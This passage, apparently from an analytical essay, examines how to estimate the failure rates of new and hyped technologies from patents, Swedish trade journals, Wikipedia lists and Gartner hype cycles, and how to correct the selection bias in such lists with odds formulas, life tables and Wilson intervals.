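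Some outcomes will stay unknown, because records are missing or a technology is still developing, but the compiler can still give a range for the success rate. If a list has 200 technologies, of which 30 succeed, 110 fail and 60 have unknown outcomes, the success rate is between 15 and 45 percent. Nobody can calculate such a range for a list compiled afterwards, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

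### New words and new combinations in patents

Patents suit this method because patent offices date every application and keep its text. A researcher can find the first patent to mention a technology without knowing whether the technology succeeded.

Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021) did this with about 6.3 million US patents granted between 1969 and 2018. They took each patent's title, abstract and claims (which define what the patent protects), removed common words and reduced the remaining words to their stems. They then searched patents filed from 1980 onward for words, phrases and pairs of words that no earlier patent in their data contained. For example, they found the first patent to use "finfet", a type of transistor, and 3,238 later patents that used the word.

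| New item | Number since 1980 | Later patents that reused it, average | Later patents that reused it, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1.0 million | 8 | 2 |
| Two consecutive words | 7.1 million | 6 | 2 |
| Three consecutive words | 11.1 million | 3 | 1 |
| Any two words in the same patent | About 670 million | 2 | 0 |

The last row has a median of zero, so at least half of the new word pairs never appeared in a later patent. The list therefore includes many unsuccessful entries, but their share is not a failure rate for technologies. An average patent contains 61 different words, which form 1,830 pairs, and most of those pairs don't describe an invention. Pairs from the last few years also had little time to reappear.

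Single words look more successful partly because Arts and colleagues first deleted every word that appears in only one patent. This probably removed many typing errors, but it also removed names that an inventor coined and nobody else adopted. Anyone compiling a list to count failures would have to keep these words and separate the coined names from the typing errors.

Two checks suggest that new word pairs carry information about technologies. Patents behind Nobel Prizes and other major awards contained more new pairs than similar patents filed in the same year. Patents that repeated a new pair cited the patent that introduced it 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for similar patents that didn't repeat it.

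Other researchers look for new combinations of classification codes, following Arthur's idea that technologies consist of other technologies. In *How Fast Is This Novel Technology Going to Be a Hit?*, Veugelers, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) treated the first European patent with a particular pair of codes as the start of a new technology. They used patents from 1978 to 1984 only to establish which pairs already existed, and began counting new ones in 1985. Of 191,400 new pairs, 10,782 (5.6 percent) appeared in at least 20 more patents within 20 years.

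The 5.6 percent figure may be too high. Veugelers and colleagues write that they exclude pairs nobody reused, since some could be clerical errors, but they also describe the 191,400 as all the new technologies in their sample "without any restriction". If the 191,400 excludes those pairs, less than 5.6 percent of all new pairs reached 20 reuses.

The result also depends on how long researchers follow each pair. The study's main example is the "onco-mouse", which Harvard researchers genetically altered to make it prone to cancer. Its patent was the first to combine a code for introducing material into animals with one for genetic engineering, and after 20 years, 220 patents had the same combination. According to the study's fitted growth curve, only about 12 of these would have appeared in the first five years. Someone who stopped counting then would have recorded the pair as failing to reach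 20, even though it came from one of the best-known inventions in biotechnology. Following citations instead of codes would have been even more misleading, because only 6 of the 220 patents cited the original.

Because patent offices re-sort old patents, a list based on codes should use the ones that examiners assigned at the time.

### Predicting reuse from the first year

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, tried to predict how inventors would reuse a new pair of codes from what was known in its first year. They studied 201,710 pairs in US patents from 2002 to 2022, and sorted them by how reuse grew over 20 years:

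- In 69 percent of cases, reuse kept growing and sped up late in the period.
- In 28 percent, it leveled off partway through, with half of the total coming in about the first seven years.
- In 3 percent, it leveled off almost immediately.

They then trained a model to predict each pair's group from seven features, such as how many patents used the pair in its first year. The model scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the year a pair first appeared scored 0.874 by itself.

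The calendar year is informative partly because the data stop in 2022. A pair from 2017 has at most about six years of data, and its total stays flat for the rest of the 20-year window, so it seems to have leveled off early. About 79 percent of the pairs in the smallest group date from 2013 or later. When Yousef and colleagues used only pairs with ten full years of data, the model scored 0.661 and the year alone scored 0.621. Much of the drop in scores came from the shorter window, in which the groups are harder to tell apart. The year still helped when every pair had the same amount of history, so the kinds of technology that people patent had probably changed too.

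The study can't show what share of new pairs inventors never reused, because the researchers kept only pairs with at least 20 reuses. They acknowledge that their results can't be used to predict whether a new technology will reach that threshold. In the European data, the same threshold excluded at least 94 percent of new pairs. Among recent pairs, it also selects those that were reused quickly. Only 67 pairs from 2021 qualified, and all of them had reached 20 reuses by the end of 2022.

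Another problem is that the records start in 2002, so a pair that inventors had used since 1995 would look new if it appeared again in 2002. Roughly half of the 201,710 pairs first appear in the records between 2002 and 2004, and some of them are probably older. To use this data to measure failure, a researcher would have to add earlier patents and keep every new pair, including those that were never reused.

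### What patents leave out

Even a complete list of patents would leave out secret inventions, everyday practices that nobody thinks of patenting, and anything the law doesn't allow people to patent. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues point out in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024) that US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, laws of nature or natural phenomena. The ban on abstract ideas rules out some software. Patent datasets also usually contain only granted patents, so they leave out abandoned applications.

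Patents also cover inventions that never became products. A patent that nobody reused may describe a machine that customers rejected, or an idea that its owner never tried to sell. A forecaster interested in commercial failure needs other records to tell the two apart.

### Adding job postings and earnings calls

Kalyani and colleagues combined patents with business records to study how jobs involving new technologies spread across the United States. They began with the full text of about three million patents by US inventors, filed between 1976 and 2014, and narrowed it down in stages:

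| What they kept | What remained |
|---|---|
| Two-word phrases that appear at least twice in one patent | 17 million phrases |
| Phrases absent from a large sample of American English from before 1970 | 1.5 million phrases |
| Phrases in patents with at least 1,000 adjusted citations in total | 36,563 phrases |
| Phrases with a Wikipedia page that seems to describe a technology | 4,277 phrases, on 2,746 pages |
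| Phrases whose use in patents grew quickly for five years, starting after 1976 | 1,899 phrases, on 1,286 pages |

Each page counts as one technology, which gives a final list of 1,286. The list ranges from smartphones and machine learning to minor items such as the ultrasonic horn.

The first two steps would suit a frozen list, since a phrase can pass them whatever happens to it later. The other three favor technologies that later succeeded. To adjust citations, the researchers divided each patent's citations up to 2018 by the average for its field and year, so 1,000 adjusted citations are what a thousand average patents would receive. The citation step alone removed about 98 percent of the remaining phrases. Many of these were surely not technologies, but the step would also have removed any technology that only a few inventors tried.

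Having a Wikipedia page is also evidence of success, because editors wrote the pages years or decades after most of these phrases first appeared. To exclude diseases and social problems, the researchers dropped pages with section titles containing words such as "problems" or "adverse effects". This rule could also remove a technology whose page has a section on what went wrong with it.

The growth rule requires a phrase to reach 100 citation-weighted patents in a year and then grow by at least 10 percent a year for five years. The researchers say this rule mostly removed older technologies, such as diesel fuel. It would also remove a new technology that stalled before reaching that level.

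They then searched 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. They used the calls to identify 276 technologies already on the list that they call economically impactful, each mentioned in more than 100 calls. These made up 21 percent of the list but appeared in 77 percent of the job postings that mentioned any technology on it.

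The 21 percent describes only technologies that had already passed three tests of success, though a forecaster could easily misread it as the chance that a new technology becomes economically important. Keeping only the 276 would add a fourth test and leave no failures to count. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the project, followed 29 technologies. "Disruptive" describes an outcome, so a list of disruptive technologies can't show how often new technologies turn out to be disruptive.

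None of this undermines the main results, which concern where jobs in successful technologies appear and how far they spread. Kalyani and colleagues also found that changing the citation threshold had little effect on those results. To estimate a failure rate, someone could draw a large random sample from the 1.5 million phrases and decide from the original patents alone which phrases name a technology, before anyone looks up what happened to those technologies.

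Job postings would be a useful but imperfect way to follow up such a sample. Employers stop mentioning a technology when it fails, but also when it becomes so common that nobody needs to mention it. Employers today rarely advertise that an office has electricity or air-conditioning, for example. A researcher who saw only the fall in mentions might record a complete success as a failure.

### What trade journals reported at the time

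Trade journal editors have to choose which new products to write about before anyone knows which will sell. Sjöö, Taalbi and colleagues (2014) used these choices to build *SWINNO*, a database of Swedish innovations. They went through more than 8,600 issues of 15 trade journals from 1970 to 2007 and found 4,145 innovations that companies had brought to market. They also recorded over 500 inventions and projects that had not reached the market by the end of 2007.

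Sjöö and colleagues included an innovation in their main list only if a journal's own writers had written an article about it and an identifiable company sold it. They ignored the journals' new-product announcements, because these contain many minor changes and favor companies with energetic publicity departments. They also left out most processes that a company used only in its own factories, since journalists rarely hear about them.

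An older Swedish list shows the effect of hindsight. In the 1980s Torkel Wallmark and Douglas McQueen compiled the 100 most important Swedish innovations from 1945 to 1980. Each had to be patented and have earned its company at least $3.5 million in sales by 1980. This excluded commercial failures, and the number of entries falls toward 1980 because recent innovations had had less time to reach that threshold. The journals have neither problem. A product could enter SWINNO in 1979 even if its maker went bankrupt in 1981.

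Editors and historians also choose for different readers. Historians usually want to explain how present technology came about, so they may easily skip an abandoned machine. Trade journal editors wrote for competitors, customers and suppliers, who needed to know about anything that might change their market. Those editors could praise a product that flopped or ignore one that later became important, and a survey of failure must include the products that flopped.

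Editors still chose products that seemed significant, so a failure rate from SWINNO would apply to innovations that informed people took seriously, and could differ from the rate for all new products. Some editors may also have been too friendly to their industry. One of the journals belonged to a foundation owned by about 150 food companies, and a longtime editor admitted that an independent journal might have looked different, though mainly in how critically it covered the industry.

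Coverage also varies between industries. No journal in the set specialized in products such as glass and cement, so the researchers found innovations in these products only through general journals. New journals tend to appear as an industry grows, as *Telekom Idag* did in 1994 when telecommunications was expanding. A field that declined early may never have had its own journal, so the researchers also included general engineering journals.

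Asking companies about their past innovations would be a poor substitute for a list drawn up beforehand. Closed companies can't answer, and surviving ones may no longer employ anyone who remembers. Even current employees may disagree. In one survey, two people at the same company each filled in the form without knowing the other had, and they gave such different numbers of innovations that the researchers dropped the question from later surveys.

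The 500 or so unsold inventions are about 11 percent of the database, but this isn't a failure rate either. Some may have reached the market after 2007, and many products that did reach it will have sold badly. It would be better to draw a random sample of innovations from the 1970s and find out how long each stayed on sale. Lund University now offers more data for this, covering 1970 to 2022, and a historical collection going back to 1889. It is also adding patent data that could show which innovations a patent search would have missed.

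Product announcements could provide a broader list for the same purpose. In the United States, the consultancy Futures Group searched more than 100 trade journals and found 8,074 innovations that companies introduced in 1982. That is almost twice as many as SWINNO has for 38 years, partly because the American economy is much larger and partly because the consultancy counted announcements. Since all the entries date from one year, a researcher could follow them for equal periods. The failure rate would probably be higher than for SWINNO, because no editor had picked out the most promising products.

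### Old versions of Wikipedia's list

Someone compiling cases with little money could start with Wikipedia's *List of emerging technologies*. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, so anyone can see the list as it stood on a given date. Like the consultancy Gartner's yearly lists, these earlier versions show which technologies people considered promising before the outcome was known.

The list's current rules exclude purely hypothetical technologies and ones already in wide use. Those rules would suit a survey well, because a hypothetical technology may never get a real trial and a widely used one has already succeeded. But a copy from about 2018 contains both kinds. It labels space-based solar power "hypothetical" and machine translation as in "diffusion", and it also includes anti-gravity. The page has notices at the top about too many unsourced entries and disputed accuracy.

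Editors gave most entries a status, so a compiler could apply the rules afterwards by keeping the entries marked as research, development or prototypes and setting aside the rest. The compiler would also have to merge duplicates and decide how to treat broad entries before looking at any outcomes. Cryogenic treatment, for example, appears under both materials and energy, and the entries range from the genetic engineering of organisms to the "thermal copper pillar bump", a tiny component for cooling circuits.

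Researchers also have to define success before judging the entries. For example, they might require that companies in at least ten countries sell the technology for its intended use. Two people could then judge each entry separately and compare their answers. Some entries would be easy to judge. The 2018 copy lists fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as research and development, and operators around the world now run them. It also includes a prediction that surgeons might transplant a human head as early as 2019, but no one performed the operation on a living patient that year.

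Many other entries would have no clear outcome yet. In the European patent data, Veugelers and colleagues found that combinations with at least 20 reuses took about 12 years on average to reach half of their expected total. The 2018 copy is only about eight years old, so a technology from it that still looks unsuccessful may just be slow. The compiler should report such cases as undecided and check them again later.

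## How often technologies expected to be transformative faded

Most new inventions never raise high expectations, so a forecaster who wants to know how often high expectations fail needs a narrower population, the technologies that people expected to be transformative. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as exaggerated promises about a technology's future that attract growing attention and often end in disappointment. The paper adds that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. To replace that "often" with a percentage, the forecaster has to define who expected the transformation and when, what they meant by "transformative", and what counts as fading.

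### Expectation, transformation and fading

When Dean Kamen introduced the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled electric vehicle, in December 2001, he predicted that it would do to the car what the car had done to the horse and buggy. Inventors often talk this way about their own products, so a population that includes every technology its inventor called transformative will be very large and probably have a high failure rate. Requiring independent experts to share the expectation will reduce the number of cases. Each prediction also needs a date, because people looking back at a famous flop may remember more excitement than there was.

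"Transformative" can mean anything from remaking an economy to changing how a company runs its computers. Most of the available data come from the yearly lists that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner (2025) describes its main list as covering the "most impactful and transformative technologies". Gartner (2015) used a looser rule, under which a technology could qualify by attracting a lot of interest or by having the potential for significant impact. NEXT Conference's *The Gartner Hype Cycle* (2012) says Gartner's analysts judged that excitement had peaked that year for both 3D printing and "bring your own device", the practice of letting employees use their own phones and laptops for work. A failure rate for such a mixed list may not apply to technologies that people compare with electricity.

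Fading can mean that people abandoned a technology, that they use it only in a niche, or that it is merely late. Gartner's own analysts found that they needed more categories than these. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, described several unusual paths:

| Term | What happens | Example in 2003 | Has it faded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | A rival replaces it before it becomes mainstream | Analog high-definition television | Yes, though its purpose survives |
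| Niche | People use it for much less than they had hoped | Virtual reality | Depends on the original hope |
| Ghost | It works, but too few people want it | Video on demand | Only if it never returns |
| Phoenix | Enthusiasm and disappointment keep alternating | Artificial intelligence | Depends on the year |
| Embedded | It survives as a feature of other products | Push technology, which sends users updates automatically | No, though the name disappears |
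| Split | Its parts develop separately | Grid computing, which links many computers to share work | Depends on the parts |

Only the first row shows a clear failure, and even there just one version of the technology failed. Video on demand, called a "ghost" in 2003, is now an ordinary way to watch films.

### How Gartner places a technology

Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who introduced the company's "hype cycle" in 1995, drew it as a curve with five stages:

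1. **Technology trigger:** a breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations:** suppliers multiply and press coverage is at its most enthusiastic.
3. **Trough of disillusionment:** early products disappoint, the press loses interest, and some suppliers fail or merge.
4. **Slope of enlightenment:** products improve and companies learn what the technology is good for.
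5. **Plateau of productivity:** mainstream use begins, typically when about 30 percent of the intended users have adopted the technology or are doing so.

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology belongs on the Hype Cycle. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they consider stock market activity, media mentions and client questions. Linden and Fenn explain that a technology's early positions depend mainly on hype, and its later ones more on performance and adoption. A technology can therefore fall into the trough because journalists have lost interest in it, even if more people use it every year.

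David Gerard, a writer critical of cryptocurrencies, objects to this switch. He traces the curve to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before it is useful to a company's computer department. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies had a future, and did not assume that a technology would recover after its publicity faded. Promoters of a struggling technology like to cite the curve at the bottom of the trough, but Gerard finds it least helpful there because they have no evidence at that point that a recovery will follow.

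Gartner's hype cycle placements are more useful as a record of expectations. Lee Rainie, who directed internet research at the Pew Research Center, thought the hype cycle often matched elite opinion, though it was not specifically based on data.

### Two hundred technologies, few complete journeys

In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's record, found none, and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. He counted more than 200 technologies on the main Hype Cycle lists, more than 50 of which appeared in only one year. He judged that only a handful had been listed from an early stage and then moved through the cycle roughly as the curve predicts. He named four: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural language search and electronic ink.

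Four in 200, or 2 percent, isn't a success rate for technologies, because a technology is among the four only if it succeeded and Gartner's analysts both noticed it early and kept it on the list until the end. Smartphones succeeded but aren't among the four because, as Gerard points out, they first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without ever having been at the peak.

The length of Gartner's lists also limits how many technologies a reader could follow through the whole cycle. If each annual list had about 40 entries, twenty lists would have 800, or an average of four years for each of 200 technologies. Linden and Fenn thought that a normal technology took five to eight years to go through the cycle, and that slow ones took one or two decades. Many technologies would therefore have left the list before finishing the cycle, even if all of them had succeeded.

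Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thought people believe in the cycle partly because they remember successes more easily than failures, and partly because they unconsciously remember their predictions as better than they were.

### Why leaving the list is not failing

Gartner follows far more technologies than it puts on its main list. In 2005 it published 68 hype cycles covering more than 1,600 technologies, according to Out-Law News (2005), and the main list had 44 entries. For the 2018 list, analysts chose 35 technologies from more than 2,000, according to TahawulTech's *2018 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle Garners Insights From More Than 2,000 Technologies* (2018). A technology that disappears from the main list may still be on another Gartner hype cycle.

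Big data, the analysis of very large collections of information, disappeared from the main list in 2015. It had been near the peak in 2013 and sliding into the trough in 2014, so BigDATAwire (2015) had expected to find it near the bottom or starting to recover. Gartner's Betsy Burton announced that the company had retired its big data hype cycle. Anyone compiling cases who counted every disappearance as a failure would record big data as a failure in 2015, although companies kept collecting and analyzing data on an enormous scale.

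Other technologies leave the Hype Cycle because they have succeeded. Spotlight AR's *Key findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) reports that computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, left that year's AI list because it had matured. Some technologies are only renamed. According to The Irish Times, companies that rented out software over the internet were once called "application service providers", and their business was later called "software as a service". Someone who compiled cases by name would record one failure and one new technology.

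Gartner now accepts that some technologies fail. In *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a company analyst explains that some enter the trough and never come out, and that Gartner regularly considers whether a missing technology became obsolete or became part of something else. Calculating a failure rate requires that distinction, but the yearly charts show only which technologies are present, so a researcher would have to trace each missing entry separately.

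Customers also affect which technologies make the list. WHYY's *Believe the hype* reported that the detailed version cost $7,500 and that its buyers were mostly entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. These buyers want to know what to buy or invest in over the next few years, so the 2018 list favored technologies likely to give companies a competitive advantage within five to ten years. As a result, computing dominates, and a new contraceptive or a better rice plant is unlikely to appear, even if it could change many lives. A failure rate calculated from these lists therefore applies mainly to business technology since 1995.

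### The Economist's estimate

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extends Mullany's review, using several decades of Gartner's placements and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. The article does not give the number of technologies, the exact years, or its test for widespread use.

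The one-fifth figure is a share of all the technologies that the journalists traced, while the six-in-ten figure is a share of only those that slumped. If the 20 in every 100 technologies that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover from a slump, then roughly 50 in every 100 slumped, because 20 is 40 percent of 50.

| Path | Number in every 100 | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
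| Slumped, then came into wide use | 20 | The internet |
| Slumped and did not recover | 30 | Web3, carbon nanotubes |
| Never slumped | 50 | Cloud computing, solar power, social media |

About 30 percent of the technologies in the article slumped and stayed down. The half that never slumped includes many successes, along with any technologies that disappeared quietly or were still rising. Depending on how many of that half failed, the overall share that faded could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, so the article doesn't establish that 80 percent of hyped technologies fail, or that 60 percent do. The 30 percent figure would also be higher if some technologies recovered from their slump without coming into wide use.

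Cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet, shows how uncertain the classification is. The Economist describes its rise as almost a straight line, with neither euphoria nor a bust. But The Register (2014) reported that Gartner had it in the trough that year, and Mullany counted it among the few technologies that had completed the cycle. They could all be right, since the use of cloud computing kept growing while enthusiasm for it rose and fell. Mullany also counted 3D printing as having completed the cycle, while The Economist cites the idea that everyone would have a printer at home as an example of hype that did not come back.

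### What academic studies tested

Researchers have mostly tested whether Gartner's curve describes real technologies, not how many of those technologies fail. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed the 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utility lists from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged the company to base it on an explicit mathematical model, so that measurements could determine a technology's position on the curve.

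In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They thought the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery might still be worth looking for, but within other models of how technologies develop. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had barely managed to verify the hype cycle, although corporate clients seemed to take its popularity as proof.

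*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) gives a more favorable result, apparently through a misreading of its source. It cites a study of 151 technologies as having demonstrated that most of them pass through all five stages before achieving wide acceptance. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), covers Gartner's lists from 2008 to 2017. Its summary describes six indices for ranking the technologies but does not give the share that completed all five stages. Augmented reality ranked first and quantum computing third, but quantum computers were not in widespread use by 2017. Ten years would also be too short to show most slow technologies going through every stage.

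### Five cases under one rule

A compiler who doesn't want to rely on Gartner's judgment can code each case by an explicit rule, such as this one:

1. Start the clock when a dated source shows that people expected the technology to reach a mass market.
2. Check what has happened exactly twenty years later.
3. Record the technology as "arrived" if at least 30 percent of its intended users have adopted it, as "abandoned" if nobody makes it any more, and as "niche" if it is still made but fewer people use it.
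4. Record it as "undecided" if twenty years have not yet passed and it has not arrived.

The 30 percent comes from Gartner's definition of the plateau, and the twenty years from the upper end of Linden and Fenn's estimate for slow technologies.

| Technology | Clock starts | Result | Why another coder might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | 1963, when the US government began a program to build an airliner | Abandoned | Factories stopped building Concorde in 1979, but airlines flew it until 2003 |
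| Virtual reality | 1995, on Gartner's first list | Niche | The excitement began before 1995, and headsets improved greatly after 2015 |
| Segway | 2001 | Abandoned | Production ended in 2020, but electric scooters had spread through many cities |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2005, on Gartner's list | Niche | Battery makers add them to electrodes, so many people may use them unknowingly |
| 3D printing at home | 2012, at Gartner's peak | Undecided until 2032 | Factories and dental laboratories already use 3D printers routinely |

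After twenty years, all four technologies with a result had faded, if "faded" means failing to reach the mass market. If it means that nobody makes the technology any more, two had. If it means that nobody uses it, none had, because Concorde was still carrying passengers in 1983 and tourists were still riding Segways in 2021. The rate is therefore 100, 50 or 0 percent, depending on the definition. None of these is a base rate, because all five cases are well known as disappointments.

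The sharpest disagreements are over how broadly to define a technology. The Segway failed as a product, but a coder who treats small electric vehicles as one technology would have to include electric scooters, and might record a success. The table lists carbon nanotubes because "nanotechnology" is too broad to code. The term covers everything from sunscreen ingredients to the molecule-sized factories that some enthusiasts expected in the 1980s, which have had very different outcomes.

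Virtual reality is easier to define, but its starting date is harder to choose. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), a cartoonist's commentary on business, notes that virtual reality was already heading for the trough on the 1995 list. Linden and Fenn called it a niche technology in 2003, and The Register found it in the trough again in 2014. Someone who started counting from the second wave of excitement, when a new generation of headsets went on sale in 2016, would have to leave the outcome undecided until 2036.

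### Technologies that came back

Any technology that seems to have faded is to some extent a censored case, like the chemical prices that stop in 1972, because it may still come into wide use after the survey ends. Speech recognition was on Gartner's first list in 1995, and Mullany writes that people thought it was almost ready but that it took decades longer. In July 2014 it was the only technology that Gartner placed on the plateau. It would have counted as a failure in a survey with ten years of follow-up but as a success in one with twenty.

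Electric cars took much longer to return. In 1900 they made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States, but gasoline cars had almost entirely replaced them by the 1930s. In 2024 they were more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many simple connected units, faded twice. In 1958 newspapers reported that the US Navy expected an early version, the perceptron, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and see. Interest collapsed in the 1970s, revived in the 1980s and sank again as other methods overtook neural networks. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks now underlie chatbots and machine translation.

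A researcher looking at these three technologies and video on demand, which cable companies were testing in the mid-1990s, would have counted all four as failures after ten years, two after twenty, and only the electric car after sixty. These technologies are here because they returned, so such a steep fall in the failure rate is not typical. But the apparent failure rate of any fixed group will tend to fall over time if some of its failures return and few of its successes are abandoned.

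Surveys rarely follow every case for the same length of time, which makes the rate harder to interpret. Suppose 100 technologies slumped ten years ago, and 30 recovered within five years and 20 more in the next five. Another 100 slumped five years ago, and 30 of them have recovered. A simple count shows that 120 of the 200, or 60 percent, have not recovered. But 70 percent had not recovered after five years, and 50 percent had not after ten. The 60 percent figure averages these two rates, so it depends on the share of recent cases in the survey. The Economist's six in ten may be a similar average.

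A life table, the method actuaries use for deaths, keeps the periods apart. In the example, 140 of the 200 technologies did not recover in their first five years, or 70 percent. Of the 70 in the older group that were still waiting, 50 did not recover in the next five years, or about 71 percent. Multiplying the two gives the chance of not recovering within ten years:

140/200 × 50/70 = 50 percent

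The method uses recent cases only for the period in which researchers observed them. It assumes that technologies still under observation have the same prospects as those that are no longer observed. Gartner's lists probably violate this assumption in both directions, because analysts remove some technologies that have matured and others that look hopeless.

Estimates of the hype cycle's length vary too much to show how long to wait before counting a technology as a failure. Linden and Fenn say a normal technology takes five to eight years. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Strategy and Strategic Planning Technologies, 2025* (2025) lists three to five years as common, while Mark Raskino, also of Gartner, told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. If Raskino is right, a survey that stopped after five years would count nearly every technology as a failure.

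A long period without progress also doesn't show that a technology is finished. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) models a network of technologies that help one another develop. Each one grows and then stalls, but it can start growing again once others have advanced far enough. This is only a simulation, so it doesn't estimate how often such revivals happen, but it fits the long absences of both electric cars and neural networks. Electric cars returned after manufacturers had improved lithium-ion batteries for camcorders and laptops, and neural networks returned after chipmakers had built fast graphics processors for video games.

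The follow-up period therefore has to match the decision the rate is meant to inform. An investor in an electric car company in 1900 needed to know the chance of success within ten or twenty years, and for that purpose the electric car counts as a failure. A city planner who asked in 1900 whether electric cars would ever fill the streets would have needed a follow-up of more than a century.

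## Measuring and correcting the bias in a base rate

A rate from a biased list is still useful if the compiler can say how strongly the list favors one kind of technology, because a short formula can then convert the list's rate into a rate for the population.

### The selection formula

Let p be the share of a population that has some property, such as a large discontinuity. Suppose a technology with the property has a chance s₁ of entering the list, and one without it has a chance s₀. From a population of N technologies, the list will contain about N × p × s₁ with the property and N × (1 − p) × s₀ without it. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds of the property on the list:

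observed odds = p/(1 − p) × s₁/s₀

The true odds, p/(1 − p), are therefore the observed odds divided by the selection ratio, s₁/s₀. The size of the list doesn't affect the bias, so a list with a tenth of all technologies is as biased as one with a thousandth if both have the same selection ratio.

AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 32 percent of its trends, which gives odds of 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. If trends with such a discontinuity were five times as likely as other trends to enter the list, the true odds are a fifth of that, about 0.094, and the true rate is about 9 percent.

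| Selection ratio | True rate implied by an observed 32% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 2% |

Nobody has measured the selection ratio for this list, so the table shows how the estimated true rate changes with the assumed ratio, but not which row is right. Readers can also use the formula to check a belief about the true rate. For example, someone who thinks only 1 percent of trends have such a jump must also think those trends were about 47 times as likely to be on the list as trends without one.

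A compiler can make a guess at the selection ratio less arbitrary by estimating a ratio for each step of selection and multiplying them. If trends with jumps were three times as likely to be nominated, twice as likely to be pursued and equally likely to have usable data, the selection ratio would be six and the true rate would be about 7 percent.

Comparing AI Impacts' 32 percent with the 8 percent that Sempere calculated from Wikipedia isn't a reliable way to estimate the ratio, which would come out at about 5.4. The two figures aren't independent, because Sempere got 8 percent by assuming that a third of his big jumps would pass a strict test, much as a third of AI Impacts' trends did. Wikipedia's list also has a selection ratio of its own.

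Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the Covid pandemic, when clinics mostly tested people with symptoms. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) derived a correction that matches the formula above when only a small part of the population has been tested. Stoye assumed only that infected people were at least as likely to get a test as others, without choosing a single value for the ratio. With a plausible range for the tests' accuracy, this was enough to show by mid-April 2020 that Covid killed a much larger share of infected people in Italy than influenza does. If we similarly assume that jumps never made a technology's trend less likely to be listed, then 32 percent is an upper limit, apart from sampling error.

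Selection bias can distort a comparison between groups less than it distorts the rates themselves. In AI Impacts' data, 13 of 16 product features jumped, compared with 7 of the other 22 metrics, so the odds of a jump were about nine times as high for features. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* gives the standard correction, which here means dividing this odds ratio by how strongly the search favored jumps among features relative to the other metrics. If the search favored jumps equally in both groups, the divisor is 1, and the factor of nine is right even though both rates are too high. If it favored jumps three times as strongly among features, the factor falls to about three.

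### Sampling error and selection error

Even a perfectly random list gives only an approximate rate, because another draw would have produced different cases. For a share p̂ observed in n independent cases, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend this interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for small samples. They found that the usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts the same margin on each side of the observed share, often contains the true value less frequently than it should.

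| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval if the cases were random |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's big jumps, 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Sempere's estimate of large, robust jumps, 4 of 50 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| AI Impacts' trends, 12 of 38 | 32% | 19% to 47% |
| AI Impacts' areas, 9 of 21 | 43% | 24% to 63% |

All four intervals are probably too narrow, because entries on both lists overlap and the 4 in 50 is an estimate rather than a count.

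Selection error adds to the uncertainty. At a selection ratio of five, AI Impacts' interval of 19 to 47 percent becomes 5 to 15 percent. If the ratio could be from two to ten, the true rate could be from about 2 to 31 percent.

Collecting more cases, like pooling more cost series, reduces only the sampling error. With 5,000 technologies from Wikipedia instead of 50, the interval around 24 percent would shrink to about 23 to 25 percent, but the selection error would stay the same. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the error that remains in an infinitely large sample an identification problem, and argues that such problems are often the main difficulty in research. *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples* (Bradley, 2023) includes a study of very large surveys that overestimated how many Americans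 had received a Covid vaccine. Bradley warns that a nonrandom sample containing 95 percent of a population can be as unsuitable as one containing 5 percent.

### Weighting and stratifying

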